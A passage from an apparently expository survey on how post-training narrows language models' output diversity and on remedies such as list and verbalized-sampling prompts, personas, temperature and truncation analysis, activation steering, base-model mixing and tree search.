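
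These are among the clearest cases of premise 3, since the base model's extra solutions are correct. But they are hard to use, because a person who draws 128 answers needs some way to find the correct one. The trained model is better for someone who takes the first answer.

One objection is that base models get many of these answers by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on problems that the models solved on fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were five of six and four of six. Base models therefore don't seem to depend on luck much more than trained ones, though the AIME figures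 come from very few problems. The programming results followed the same pattern, and luck is a weaker explanation for them because a guess is unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests.

Other researchers reached more favourable conclusions about reinforcement learning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that measured the reasoning as well as the final answer, and one in which longer, carefully controlled training did expand coverage. Both are reasonable replies to Yue and colleagues, because a right answer with wrong reasoning is a poor option for anyone who needs to rely on the method, and the trained models in the 2025 comparison may have stopped learning too early. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training could overtake the base model. When they raised the number of answers per problem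 during training from 8 to 32, coverage improved slightly, but the base model's coverage was still higher in the end.

Cai and colleagues also explain why standard training has trouble reaching new solutions. A popular method called GRPO adjusts the probability of each answer in a group according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of rewards in the group

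A small constant added to the denominator prevents division by zero. If every answer fails, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. The rewards then provide no training signal for that problem, even though the model most needs a new option on problems like this.

Their remedy has three steps, which they repeat for three rounds:

1. Draw 256 samples for each training problem to find out which ones the model solves easily, rarely or never.
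2. Have a stronger model write worked solutions to 20 problems, ten that the model solves only after many attempts and ten just beyond its reach, and train on those.
3. Run ordinary reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty, so that the new solutions become more frequent.

They tested this on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using two years of AIME problems and a set of 500 other math problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered coverage with 256 samples by an average of 0.5 percentage points compared with the starting models, a much smaller loss than in some of Yue and colleagues' tests. The new method raised coverage by 9.8 points.

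The gain probably depends on the stronger model's solutions, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning finds new options by itself. It is consistent with another result from Yue and colleagues, who found that a model trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoner, had higher coverage than its base model however many samples they drew.

Learning from other models' worked solutions may also be why Olmo 3's Think model lost most of its diversity without losing coverage in mathematics. But Karouzos and colleagues drew only 16 samples per problem, which may be too few to show a loss of coverage. In many of Yue and colleagues' comparisons, the base model moved ahead only after tens or hundreds of samples.

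## Asking for several options: brainstorming prompts and groups of agents

Premise 4 is that inference-time methods recover options a model would otherwise miss. Of these methods, asking for several options instead of one takes the fewest resources.

If the bakery's owner asks for a plan in four separate conversations, the model samples each answer independently from the same probabilities, and all four may propose the most typical plan, repairing the oven. If she asks for four options in one reply, the model writes each option with the earlier ones in its context. Lists of options are typically varied, so the model is unlikely to propose the repair four times.

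An idealised case shows roughly how much this can help. Suppose the model picks each new option from those it hasn't yet given, in proportion to their original probabilities. The last column below uses the earlier example in which raters' preference for familiar text cubed the base model's probabilities.

| Chance that the school kitchen appears | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| In four separate answers | 19% | 0.6% |
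| In one list of four | 42% | 11% |

The list roughly doubles the kitchen's chance of being suggested by the base model and multiplies it by 20 for the trained one, because even a heavily favoured option can take only one place on the list. In practice, though, a model can fill the other places with minor variations on the repair, and its first suggestion may make the later ones more like it.

Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, measured the difference with GPT-4o. They asked it for ideas for physical products that college students could buy for under $50, and scored diversity from cosine similarities, as Karouzos and colleagues did. A hundred ideas sampled from long lists scored 0.679, compared with 0.452 for a hundred ideas generated one per session. Ideas that business students had submitted for the same task in 2021 scored 0.773.

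### Verbalized sampling

The best-known refinement of the list prompt also asks for probabilities. It has three steps:

1. Ask for a handful of candidates with a number for each, for example "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities", followed by the task.
2. The model writes the candidates and puts a probability beside each.
3. The user, or a program, draws one candidate, either in proportion to the stated probabilities or with equal chances. Someone who wants the whole option set skips the draw.

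*Verbalized Sampling* illustrates this with jokes about coffee. Five separate requests all produced the same joke (the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged), while one request for five jokes with their probabilities produced five different ones. According to the paper, a collapsed model returns the most typical response to any prompt. When the prompt asks for a distribution of jokes, the most typical response should resemble the distribution the model learned in pretraining.

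The main experiments used 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, with 30 responses per prompt. Diversity is again based on cosine similarity, but here it is a percentage averaged over models.

| | Single requests | Plain list | Verbalized sampling | Verbalized sampling after step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 25.8 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 38.2 |
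| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 62.9 |

Verbalized sampling produced outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as single requests did, but asking for a plain list achieved 59% to 89% of that gain. Human raters also judged the diversity of pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 to 4. For stories, their average rating was 2.74 with single requests, 2.76 with a plain list and 3.06 with verbalized sampling, which suggests that asking for probabilities made most of the difference. For jokes, the list accounted for nearly all of the increase (1.83, 2.93 and 3.01).

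Stronger models benefited more, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gaining 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as their smaller versions. Plain lists and basic verbalized sampling lowered the quality scores given by a judge model, but less for the larger models. The larger models' scores rose when verbalized sampling had them reason before answering. Stronger models presumably cope better because writing five good candidates and their probabilities in one reply is harder than writing one candidate. The paper also found that quality falls when a single call asks for too many candidates, so it used five at a time.

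In one experiment, greater variety had a measurable benefit. GPT-4.1 wrote 1,000 competition-style mathematics problems under each kind of prompt, another model solved them, and the researchers trained small models on the solutions. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters averaged 40.7% on three mathematics tests before training. Training on problems requested one at a time lowered its average to 34.5%, while problems from plain lists raised it to 42.1% and problems from verbalized sampling raised it to 45.5%.

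An independent comparison found that verbalized sampling had no consistent advantage over plain lists. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked for up to 100 answers to questions that have many, and measured how much of the set of answers the replies covered. With GPT-4o, a plain request for all the answers covered 92.8%, and the same request with probabilities covered 87.2%. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. The original verbalized-sampling wording, which was placed in the system prompt, did worse with both models, but so did a plain request placed there, so the placement is probably the cause. The lists were also far longer than the five candidates the method normally uses.

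### What the stated probabilities mean

A number beside an option could mean how often the model would give that option, how common the option is in the world, or how likely it is to be right.

The stated probabilities almost certainly don't match how often repeated single requests produce each answer. If they did, the coffee joke about the mugging would have been listed at close to 100%. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* treats this mismatch as a general feature of assistant models, which can describe a spread of answers better than they can sample from it.

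The second meaning has some support. *BehaviorBench* (2026) tested models on nine tasks about how groups of people behave. Distributions that models stated in one reply tended to be closer to the real ones than distributions built from many simulated individuals. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling's developers also compared its numbers with word frequencies in a body of text, using closed sets such as countries and programming languages. But the numbers can't be taken literally. In one example, a model asked to name a US state listed California at 0.25, Alaska at 0.17, Maine at 0.15, Vermont at 0.12 and South Dakota at 0.11. That leaves 0.20 for the other 45 states, including Texas and New York.

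Stated probabilities are better calibrated in some models than in others. *Hearsay or Fact?* cites work in which models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, though asking for several guesses with a probability for each reduced the error. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) compared stated probabilities with the frequencies of repeated answers. The frequencies were better calibrated for GPT-4.1 mini, and the stated probabilities were better calibrated for GPT-5.4 nano.

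Even if the 5% beside the school kitchen in the bakery's list were accurate, it would measure only how often people propose that option, which has little to do with whether it would work. Drawing from the list in proportion to the percentages would select the kitchen 5% of the time, as a single request to the base model does. Weighted draws make sense for imitating a population, and *Verbalized Sampling* used them to simulate people deciding how much to give to charity. The bakery owner has only one cake to deliver, so she should read the whole list. She still has to choose well from it, and when Zhao and colleagues used verbalized sampling to predict Hacker News users' positions, it more than doubled coverage without raising accuracy.

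### Two results on asking for thousands of ideas

An early test of asking for thousands of options had discouraging results. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, write 4,000 research ideas on each of seven topics, but only about 200 per topic were distinct. The share of new ideas fell with each batch until the number of distinct ideas levelled off, even though every prompt listed the titles of all earlier ideas and told the model not to repeat them.

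Terwiesch and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in July 2026. They measured the distance from each of 200 student ideas to the nearest GPT-4o idea. The distance shrank as they added more GPT-4o ideas, and was still shrinking when they reached 1,000.

| | Si and colleagues | Terwiesch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Research projects on prompting language models | Products for students under $50 |
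| Model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
| Prompt | Example ideas, ten papers and all earlier titles | Plain request for ideas, repeated in 20 sessions |
| Measure | Ideas with a similarity of 0.8 or less to every earlier one | Average distance from a student's idea to the nearest model idea |
| Result | About 200 in 4,000, levelling off | 0.546 with 100 ideas, 0.478 with 1,000 |

The tasks and models differ, but the measures alone could account for much of the disagreement. Another model idea can never increase the distance from a student's idea to the nearest model idea, so the second measure can only fall or stay level. Its rate of decline is more informative, and it was slow: ten times as many ideas cut the average distance by an eighth, and the distance for the student idea that was hardest to match by 7%. One model could easily produce both results. A fiftieth desk organiser would add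 nothing to a count of distinct ideas, but it might be slightly closer to some student's desk organiser than the previous 49 were.

At 1,000 ideas, the average distance of 0.478 corresponds to a similarity of about 0.52. Two random student ideas had a similarity of 0.22, so the nearest model idea was usually related to the student's but probably not the same product. The count of 200 is also rough, because some of the discarded research ideas may have been distinct. Schaeffer and colleagues found that replies with a similarity above 0.8 can contain different ideas.

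Starting a fresh conversation for each request doesn't solve the problem. In *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models*, Luo, King and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 for five interesting battlefields in world history 1,000 times. The 5,000 answers included only 19 different battlefields, all in Europe and America. Each list was varied, but the model gave nearly the same list every time.

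Their remedy adds randomness from outside the model. A program puts a random common noun at the start of the prompt, as in "Related to FOOD", and begins each new sentence with three random letters for the model to complete. A model asked for a world history topic with the letters "Pas" might write about pasta and the silk road. With these cues, the same 1,000 requests produced 1,307 battlefields on several continents, and a relevance score fell only from 1.00 to 0.98.

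These counts don't measure whether the extra ideas are good. In an earlier part of their study, Terwiesch and colleagues had college-age Americans rate how likely they were to buy each of 400 products, half from students and half from GPT-4. The average likelihood was 40.4% for the students' ideas and 46.4% or 49.3% for GPT-4's, depending on whether its prompt included examples of good ideas. GPT-4 supplied 35 of the 40 best-rated products, although its ideas were much more alike than the students'. The further a student's idea was from anything GPT-4 had proposed, the less people wanted to buy it. In this task, the ideas the model missed were worse on average, which weakens premise 3, though five student ideas made the top 40.

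### Personas, constraints and other people's problems

Terwiesch and colleagues also tried to make GPT-4o's ideas more varied. Each method below produced 100 ideas for comparison.

| Method | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students, without AI | 0.773 |
| A random student persona for each session | 0.757 |
| Problems from students, solutions from the model | 0.739 |
| A random design constraint for each session | 0.735 |
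| Drafting ideas, then revising them to differ | 0.698 |
| A random Shakespeare sonnet before the request | 0.686 |
| Plain lists | 0.679 |
| Making each idea bolder, twice | 0.575 |

The personas included a nursing student who works night shifts, and the constraints included folding flat to fit in an envelope. Both gave the model a different starting point. The sonnets also changed the prompt, but they were unrelated to products and barely helped. Asking for bolder ideas backfired because the model kept making ideas bolder in the same way, and many of the revised products had added scents.

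Realistic prompts sometimes worked better than stranger ones. Varied but realistic students produced more diverse ideas than a cast that included a Mars colonist and a sentient cloud. The best constraints were extreme but possible, such as working at the summit of Mount Everest. Impossible ones, such as being made of solidified moonlight, did worse.

For the second-best method, the researchers gave the model 100 student ideas and asked for different solutions to the same problems. Much of the variety therefore came from the students, who had noticed 100 things that annoy people at college. This is useful to a company with customers to consult, but the bakery's owner already has her problem and needs a solution.

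Cosine similarity may exaggerate people's advantage in such comparisons. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) point out in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* that a smart kettlebell and a smart skipping rope had a similarity of 0.71 because GPT-4o described both in terms of sensors and apps, while two people's advice to eat more fruit scored only 0.37. They instead sorted fitness products by context, psychological need and physical form, which allows 810 combinations. Ninety-nine people with ten ideas each covered 208 combinations, while 99 GPT-4o sessions covered 89.

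They then separated two causes. One is that every session starts in the same region, which can be seen in the first ideas. The other is that each session stays close to where it started, which can be seen in how many new categories each further idea adds.

| | Combinations covered by 99 sessions | New categories per idea within a session |
|---|---|---|
| People | 208 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o | 89 | 1.02 |
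| GPT-4o, famous fitness innovators as personas | 164 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary people as personas | 208 | 0.88 |

Within a session, GPT-4o's ideas moved as far from their starting point as a person's do, but its sessions all started with similar ideas. Giving it ordinary personas, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, fixed this but kept each session closer to its starting point, presumably because the persona stays in the context throughout.

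A second prompt counters that by having the model draft ten short titles, revise them to be bolder and more different, and then write them out. Combined with ordinary personas, this raised the number of new categories per idea from 0.88 to 1.07. Over 83 sessions each, the combined method covered 240 combinations, compared with 196 for people. The same draft-and-revise procedure did not improve people's results. Some of the model's gain may come from writing all ten ideas at once, because the improvement over personas alone was smaller when the model wrote them one at a time.

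### Groups of agents

Several copies of a model with different personas could also discuss the problem. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether discussion widens the range of ideas. Groups of agents, mostly running on DeepSeek-V3, debated a research topic until an editor agent wrote up one proposal. Each type of group held 50 discussions on each of 20 topics. The paper measured diversity with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct ideas in a set.

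Groups of junior researchers with no leader scored 8.08, while teams of experts from different fields scored only 4.65. Groups in which a senior expert led juniors also produced a narrow range of ideas. The narrowing appeared when expertise came with a hierarchy or assigned roles. Expertise alone did not cause it, since senior personas produced more variety than junior ones in groups where all the agents spoke as equals.

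DeepSeek-V3, which was also the judge, rated the expert teams' proposals higher for overall quality, 8.50 out of 10 against 7.88. The juniors' proposals scored highest for workability. A user might reasonably prefer the experts for one solid proposal, but would prefer the juniors for a wide range of options.

Larger groups added little diversity. As groups grew from three agents to seven, the Vendi score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47. Multiplying these scores by group size gives an effective number of ideas of about 3.1 for three agents and 3.3 for seven.

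People who brainstorm together produce fewer ideas than the same people working alone, partly because it is hard to think while listening. Agents don't lose ideas while waiting for their turn, so their discussions more likely narrow because each agent writes with the others' contributions in its context. The first proposal then steers the rest, as the first item in a list does. Consistent with this, diversity at the start of a discussion was highest when the agents wrote down their ideas before seeing anyone else's. Splitting a group into subgroups also helped. Diversity rebounded midway through the discussion, and criticism was more sustained later on.

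These results come from comparing groups with other groups, so they are better evidence about how to organise a discussion than about whether to have one. Organisation also has limits, since GPT-5.1's proposals tended to stay within the same narrow range of ideas whatever the groups' personas and structure.

Pooling ideas without discussion is simpler. Terwiesch and colleagues pooled equal numbers of product ideas from four companies' models. The pool scored 0.763, which was not significantly different from the students' score. The best model scored 0.756 alone, so most of the benefit of pooling was not having to know beforehand which model was best.

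### Whether prompts can undo the collapse

Some researchers doubt that anything done at inference time can solve the problem. *PRISM* (2026), which introduces a method for producing varied outputs on demand, attributes the loss of diversity partly to decoding and partly to the training data and learned weights, which a prompt does not change. Yet *Verbalized Sampling* reports that its prompts produced gains after every stage of post-training it tested and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity.

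The two sides measure different things. Studies of post-training compare different models' answers to the same prompt, while studies of prompting vary the prompt given to one model. A model has a separate set of probabilities for each prompt, so the chance that it suggests the school kitchen when asked "What should I do?" may be 0.14%, even if the chance that it includes the kitchen in a list of options is 80 times as high.

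How much the prompt has to widen the range of ideas still depends on the model's weights. Deng and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer reasoning model. Without personas, the first ideas from ten sessions covered 4.2 categories on average, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.3 for people. The minimum is 3, so the ten sessions began with almost the same idea. Combining ordinary personas with draft-and-revise prompts still performed best.

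A diversity score can also rise without a matching rise in the number of distinct options. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded requests for metaphors, one measure of variety nearly tripled while the effective number of ideas barely changed. Deng and colleagues' categories are better evidence because they depend on what a product is for, not on how the model describes it.

Recovering variety is also easier than recovering a particular option. A prompt that tells the model to think like a school caretaker would probably bring up the kitchen, but an owner who thought to write that prompt would have little need for the answer. Random personas don't require her to know where to look, but most will be no use for a broken oven, so she would have to run many sessions and read many poor suggestions to find the one she wants.

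## Drawing many samples and raising the temperature

A user can run the same prompt many times instead of changing it. The number of runs needed to see a rare option depends on how far post-training has sharpened the model's probabilities. If the school kitchen has a 5% chance of appearing in each draw from the base model, the bakery's owner needs 59 draws for a 95% chance of seeing it. If post-training has cubed the probabilities and cut the kitchen's chance to 0.14%, the owner needs 2,126.

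Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the five-option example, a temperature of 3 takes the cube root of the cubed probabilities, which restores the original ones exactly. The kitchen's probability returns to 5%, and 59 draws are enough again.

But this calculation leaves out replies that aren't plans. Suppose the trained model can also produce 1,000 nonsensical replies, each with a probability of one in a million. Together they make up only 0.1% of its output, but a higher temperature makes them more likely too.

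| Temperature | School kitchen | Nonsense | Draws for a 95% chance of the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14% | 0.1% | about 2,130 |
| 1.5 | 0.85% | 7% | about 350 |
| 2 | 1.4% | 37% | about 215 |
| 3 | 0.9% | 82% | about 325 |

The chance of drawing the kitchen option peaks at a temperature of around 2, then falls as more of the replies become nonsense. An owner who can discard nonsense at a glance still gains a lot, because she goes through 215 draws instead of 2,130. She would gain less if she had to check each reply carefully.

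Temperature can't favour the kitchen over the nonsense because it has no information about which replies make sense. Skobelev and colleagues express this as an identity for any two answers a and b, where q is the original probability and q_T the probability at temperature T:

log(q_T(a) / q_T(b)) = (1/T) × log(q(a) / q(b))

Raising the temperature shrinks the log ratio between any two answers' probabilities by the same factor, so their ranking never changes. An answer that starts out less likely than a nonsensical one stays less likely at every temperature.

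### One token at a time

The table applies temperature to whole replies, but real decoders apply it to each token in turn. Skobelev and colleagues prove that raising the temperature over whole replies never makes two samples more likely to match. Raising it token by token can make a match more likely.

In their example, a model either stops at once, with probability 0.4, or continues, with probability 0.6, to one of 100 equally likely endings. Two draws are the same with probability 0.4² + 0.6² × 0.01, or about 16%. A higher temperature pushes the first choice towards 50–50, so the model gives its one short answer more often, while the endings stay equally likely. The chance that two draws are the same therefore rises towards 25%.

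*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), a study of interacting language models, found a pattern like the one in the bakery table. Within a run, meanings generally varied more at intermediate temperatures than at zero or the highest setting. At a temperature of 2, some of the text was fragmented or barely coherent.

### Valid answers and varied ones

In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked GPT-5.5 for a random city, and it answered "Valparaíso, Chile" the vast majority of the time. They trace such repetition to the model's next-token probabilities and ask how much any sampling rule could reduce it.

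Let V be the set of valid responses to a prompt and p(y) the probability of response y. They define

validity = the sum of p(y) over all y in V

diversity = exp(H) ÷ the number of responses in V

Here H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over valid responses only, rescaled to sum to one. So exp(H) is the effective number of valid responses, and diversity is the share of the valid set that the model effectively uses. If the bakery's five options were the only valid responses, diversity would be 0.82 for the base model and 0.45 after training. The definition treats all valid responses as equally good, so including the best one counts no more than including any other.

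A next token is valid if at least one valid response starts with the text so far followed by that token. The paper describes two ways in which a model's probabilities could match the valid set:

- Order calibration: every valid next token is at least as probable as every invalid one.
- Shape calibration: each next token's probability is proportional to the number of valid responses that continue from it.

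Suppose a model is asked for a random US state and has written "North" so far. Order calibration requires "Carolina" and "Dakota" to rank above all other continuations, and shape calibration requires them to be equally likely. A model that gives "Carolina" 98% and "Dakota" 1% can meet the first requirement while falling far short of the second.

### Good openings far down the ranking

To test order calibration, Banayeeanzade and colleagues forced a model to continue with a chosen token and then let it finish greedily. A judge model scored the result from 1 to 10 for grammar, sense and overall quality, and they used a threshold of 9 to separate valid tokens from invalid ones. The table shows some of the tokens they tried after "In", the first word of a very short story by Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model.

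| Rank of the forced token | How the story then began | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In 2045 | 10 |
| 43 | Inedible | 8 |
| 201 | In Obsidian City | 10 |
| 208 | Ineeded | 7 |
| 10,002 | In Eco-Station 42 | 10 |
| 23,606 | In gone | 7 |
| 42,273 | In cartoons | 10 |

Good and bad openings are mixed together far down the list. Keeping only the top 42 tokens excludes "Inedible" but also loses Obsidian City. Keeping enough tokens to include the cartoons also lets in "Ineeded".

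This trade-off is between precision, the share of kept tokens that are valid, and recall, the share of valid continuations that remain reachable. The researchers extended the test to three consecutive tokens, trying 100 candidates at each step, for a total of a million branches. Even with the best possible cutoffs, some precision or recall was lost, and the trade-off got worse with each step.

The paper covers 14 models. Across the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, larger models had slightly better trade-offs overall. But with precision held at 80%, recall stayed low and did not rise steadily with size.

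These labels are approximate. The judge agreed with human annotators on about 81% of 100 examples, and with GPT-5.4 on only 73%. Finishing each story with ten random samples instead of one greedy continuation barely changed the results, so the completion method is unlikely to explain them.

### How small losses multiply

The effect on a whole response can be much larger than the effect on one token. Suppose a decoder keeps some top-ranked tokens at each step and draws evenly from them. Banayeeanzade and colleagues show that precision and recall for the whole response are then products of suitably averaged precision and recall at each step:

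whole precision = α₁ × α₂ × … × α_d

whole recall = β₁ × β₂ × … × β_d

where d is the length in tokens. They call a step hard if high precision there always costs recall. Formally, whenever −log α is at most η, −log β is at least ρ. If at least m steps are hard and the decoder produces a valid response with probability at least 1 − δ, then

whole recall ≤ exp(−ρ × (m − log(1/(1 − δ)) / η))

as long as the inner bracket is positive.

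In the proof, a decoder that must be valid 90% of the time can lose only a little precision in total over the whole response. It can take that loss at a few hard steps, where it keeps a broad set of tokens. It must cut strictly at all the others, and each strict cut removes a fixed fraction of the remaining valid continuations.

Suppose that at each of 30 hard steps, keeping precision at 98% or better means losing at least 10% of the valid continuations. If 90% of responses must be valid, the decoder can let precision fall below 98% at about five steps. It loses at least 10% of the valid continuations at each of the other 25 or so, which leaves at most about 7% of valid responses reachable. With 100 hard steps, less than 0.005% would remain reachable.

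This applies to every rule that keeps the most probable tokens and drops the rest, however cleverly it decides where to stop. The common rules differ only in how they place the cutoff:

- Top-k with k = 40 admits at least 38 wrong continuations after "North".
- Top-p with a threshold of 0.9 drops "Dakota" whenever "Carolina" alone has 98%.
- Min-p keeps tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. At a tenth, it also drops "Dakota" in that case.

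Combining a cutoff with temperature doesn't avoid the theorem, because temperature leaves the tokens in the same order.

However, the theorem has limited implications for ordinary sampling. It assumes that the decoder draws evenly from the tokens it keeps, so any invalid token it keeps is as likely to be drawn as a valid one. Ordinary sampling draws tokens in proportion to their probability, so it can keep unlikely tokens with little added risk of an invalid response. With no cutoff, every valid response remains possible, though perhaps very unlikely.

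Recall is also measured over texts, but an owner looking for a plan cares about distinct options. A cutoff that removes 93% of valid texts might leave hundreds of wordings of the kitchen option, or it might remove the only opening that leads to it. The experiments on story openings don't show which is more common for plans.

### When the order is right but the shape is wrong

A second theorem covers temperature. It assumes the ideal case for order calibration, with valid tokens always at the top of the ranking, and supposes that each token is less probable than the one above it by a constant factor. For responses of a fixed length, with m steps at which the model has at least two valid choices, a validity of at least 1 − ε implies

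diversity ≤ exp(−m × c(ε))

where c(ε) is positive and approaches log 2 as ε approaches zero. At the strictest validity requirements, the upper limit on diversity therefore roughly halves with every such step.

The reason is easiest to see when each step has two valid tokens. If each token is q times as probable as the one ranked above it, the invalid tokens, which rank below the second, have a combined probability of about q². Keeping that under 1% requires q to be at most 0.1, so the second valid token can be at most a tenth as likely as the first. One such step limits diversity to 68%, and ten limit it to about 2%. A higher temperature would bring the probabilities of the two valid tokens closer together, but it would also make the invalid tokens more likely.

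The researchers found that real probabilities, though not exactly geometric, typically fall steeply near the top and then flatten into a long tail. They also tested tasks with a known set of valid answers. When Llama 3.1 8B had to name a US state, they set the cutoff at each step using the number of valid tokens, but not which tokens those were. Combined with a suitable temperature, this cutoff achieved perfect validity and diversity. The model had ranked the valid tokens first, and the ordinary rules had failed only because they put the cutoff in the wrong place. Even the cutoff based on the number of valid tokens fell short when the task was to produce random digits with a constraint on their sum.

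Finding a plan for the bakery is probably more like the constrained digits than the list of states, because whether an early token is valid depends on the rest of the plan. This is a guess, since nobody can list all the valid plans.

In another experiment, the researchers restricted the first two tokens of each response to those the judge had labelled valid, whatever their rank. The responses had an average semantic diversity of 0.40, compared with 0.33, 0.29 and 0.25 for the best settings of top-k, min-p and top-p that kept validity at 80% or more. The scores varied widely between prompts, so the ranking is only suggestive, but it fits the claim that cutoffs discard meaningfully different responses. The filter is only a diagnostic tool, since building it required completing and judging thousands of responses.

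### What very large samples contain

If ordinary sampling leaves every output possible, rare outputs should appear in a large enough collection. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, collected 1.1 million poems from 16 open models at each model's default settings. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, yet each also produced between about 9,800 and 20,100 different pairs of rhyming words, most of them very rarely. The most common 1% of pairs accounted for 31–50% of all uses, compared with 12% in a much smaller collection of published human poems.

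This supports the idea of a long tail, but it doesn't test repeated sampling from one prompt. The poems came from 70,680 different prompts, covering 15 poetic forms and 248 topics, and each model wrote roughly one poem per prompt. Much of the variety may therefore come from the prompts.

Many users can't adjust the temperature. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, top-p and top-k, according to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Claude Fable 5.1 rejects any temperature or top-p other than the default, according to the documentation of LiteLLM, a tool for calling different models. *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, includes an error message for a model that accepts only a temperature of 1. However, GPT-5.2 accepts both temperature and top-p when its reasoning is off, according to *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, another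 thread on that forum. Users can still draw more samples from models that fix these settings.

### Steering the model's internal states

Both theorems take the model's ranking of next tokens as given, so they don't limit methods that change the ranking. These methods include changing the prompt and activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's hidden state during generation.

*Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-Time Stiefel Activation Steering* (Zhu, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) uses steering to make parallel runs differ. At every token, the program collects the hidden states of all the runs from one layer and treats them as the edges of a many-dimensional box. If the runs are alike, the edges point in nearly the same direction and the box has almost no volume. The program adds a vector to each state to make the volume as large as possible. The added vectors must be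 at right angles to one another. Their length is fixed, because a vector that is too long would destroy the information in the state.

In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 20 tests for each of a set of programs. At a temperature of 1, the tests from ordinary sampling executed 60% of the programs' lines, and those from steered runs executed 91%. The share of tests that ran without an error also rose from 12% to 42%, so part of the gain came from more working tests rather than more varied ones.

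The results on scientific ideas were more modest. With Qwen2.5-3B at a temperature of 0.2, steering raised a judge model's score for the number and variety of ideas from 2.7 to 5.1 out of 10. Ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1 already scored 5.4, and steering at that temperature raised the score to 5.8. The average of all the scores rose only from 5.71 to 5.80. The tested models had at most 3 billion parameters, and the method requires access to hidden states, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial models.

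Random changes to a model's internal numbers are riskier. *PRISM* added noise to the vectors for a few special tokens in the prompt. This raised diversity in models that had never trained with such noise, but their story quality fell by about 3 to 6 points out of 100. Diversity and quality both rose in models trained to use the noise to choose between good answers.

### Drawing from the base model, or from two models

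If post-training made an option rare, the base model may still propose it. Springer and colleagues found that base models wrote more varied stories than assistants, even when the assistants brainstormed ideas first or wrote several stories in one context. But base models often write poor replies. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) drew ten replies per prompt from the base and assistant versions of Llama 3 8B. On average, the base model's ten replies had 8.1 distinct meanings and the assistant's had 2.6. A scoring model gave the base model's replies an average quality score of 1.3 and the assistant's 7.6.

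Low average quality may be acceptable to someone who wants one rare option. In the bakery example, the base model proposes the kitchen about 35 times as often as the trained model. Even if all of the trained model's kitchen plans were usable, the base model would still produce more usable ones as long as more than about 3% of its own were usable. The owner would have to read many bad replies to find a usable plan, though.

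Wang and colleagues tried to combine the advantages of both models by switching between them within a reply. In their best version, the assistant writes the next word if its top choice is punctuation or formatting. Otherwise, the base model writes the word if the probability of its own top choice is below a threshold, which suggests that many continuations are plausible. If not, the assistant writes it. The base model therefore contributes most near the start of a reply, where a different word can lead to a different idea.

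They tested this on requests from the *Artificial Hivemind* study, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama assistant together with its base model. They set the threshold so that average quality matched min-p's. Most pairs of replies were still fairly similar, but about 15% had a similarity below 0.6, compared with 8% for min-p and 5% for top-p.

In a separate evaluation, four annotators found the mixture's replies more varied than the assistant's in 79% of comparisons on one set of prompts and 64% on another. They also rated the mixture's replies higher in quality, at 4.0 against 2.8 out of 5 on the first set, although a scoring model rated the two about equally. The scoring model gave the assistant 5.9, well below the 7.6 it gave the assistant at default settings on other prompts, so the temperature used in this evaluation may have damaged the assistant's writing.

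Whether switching between models helps depends on the second model. Wang and colleagues scored the range of good trade-offs between diversity and quality, where a higher score is better. An assistant paired with its base model scored 0.47, a single assistant 0.20, and a pair of assistants 0.01. The paired models switched in mid-sentence, which two separately trained assistants may handle badly. Pooling finished ideas from several companies' models, as Terwiesch and colleagues did, avoids that problem.

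## Tree search over actions and plans

Repeated sampling starts every answer from scratch, which wastes a good beginning whenever the ending goes wrong. Tree search builds answers step by step and keeps the unfinished ones, so a program can go back to a promising beginning and continue it differently. The program cycles through the first four steps below until it finds a solution or runs out of budget, then takes the fifth:

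1. Propose: the model reads the situation and the steps so far, and suggests several next steps. Each becomes a branch.
2. Evaluate: a judge, often the same model, scores the branches.
3. Expand: the program picks a promising branch and asks the model what could follow it.
4. Back up: scores from the new branches change the values of the branches that led to them.
5. Act: the program takes the first step of the best path, or returns the whole path as a plan.

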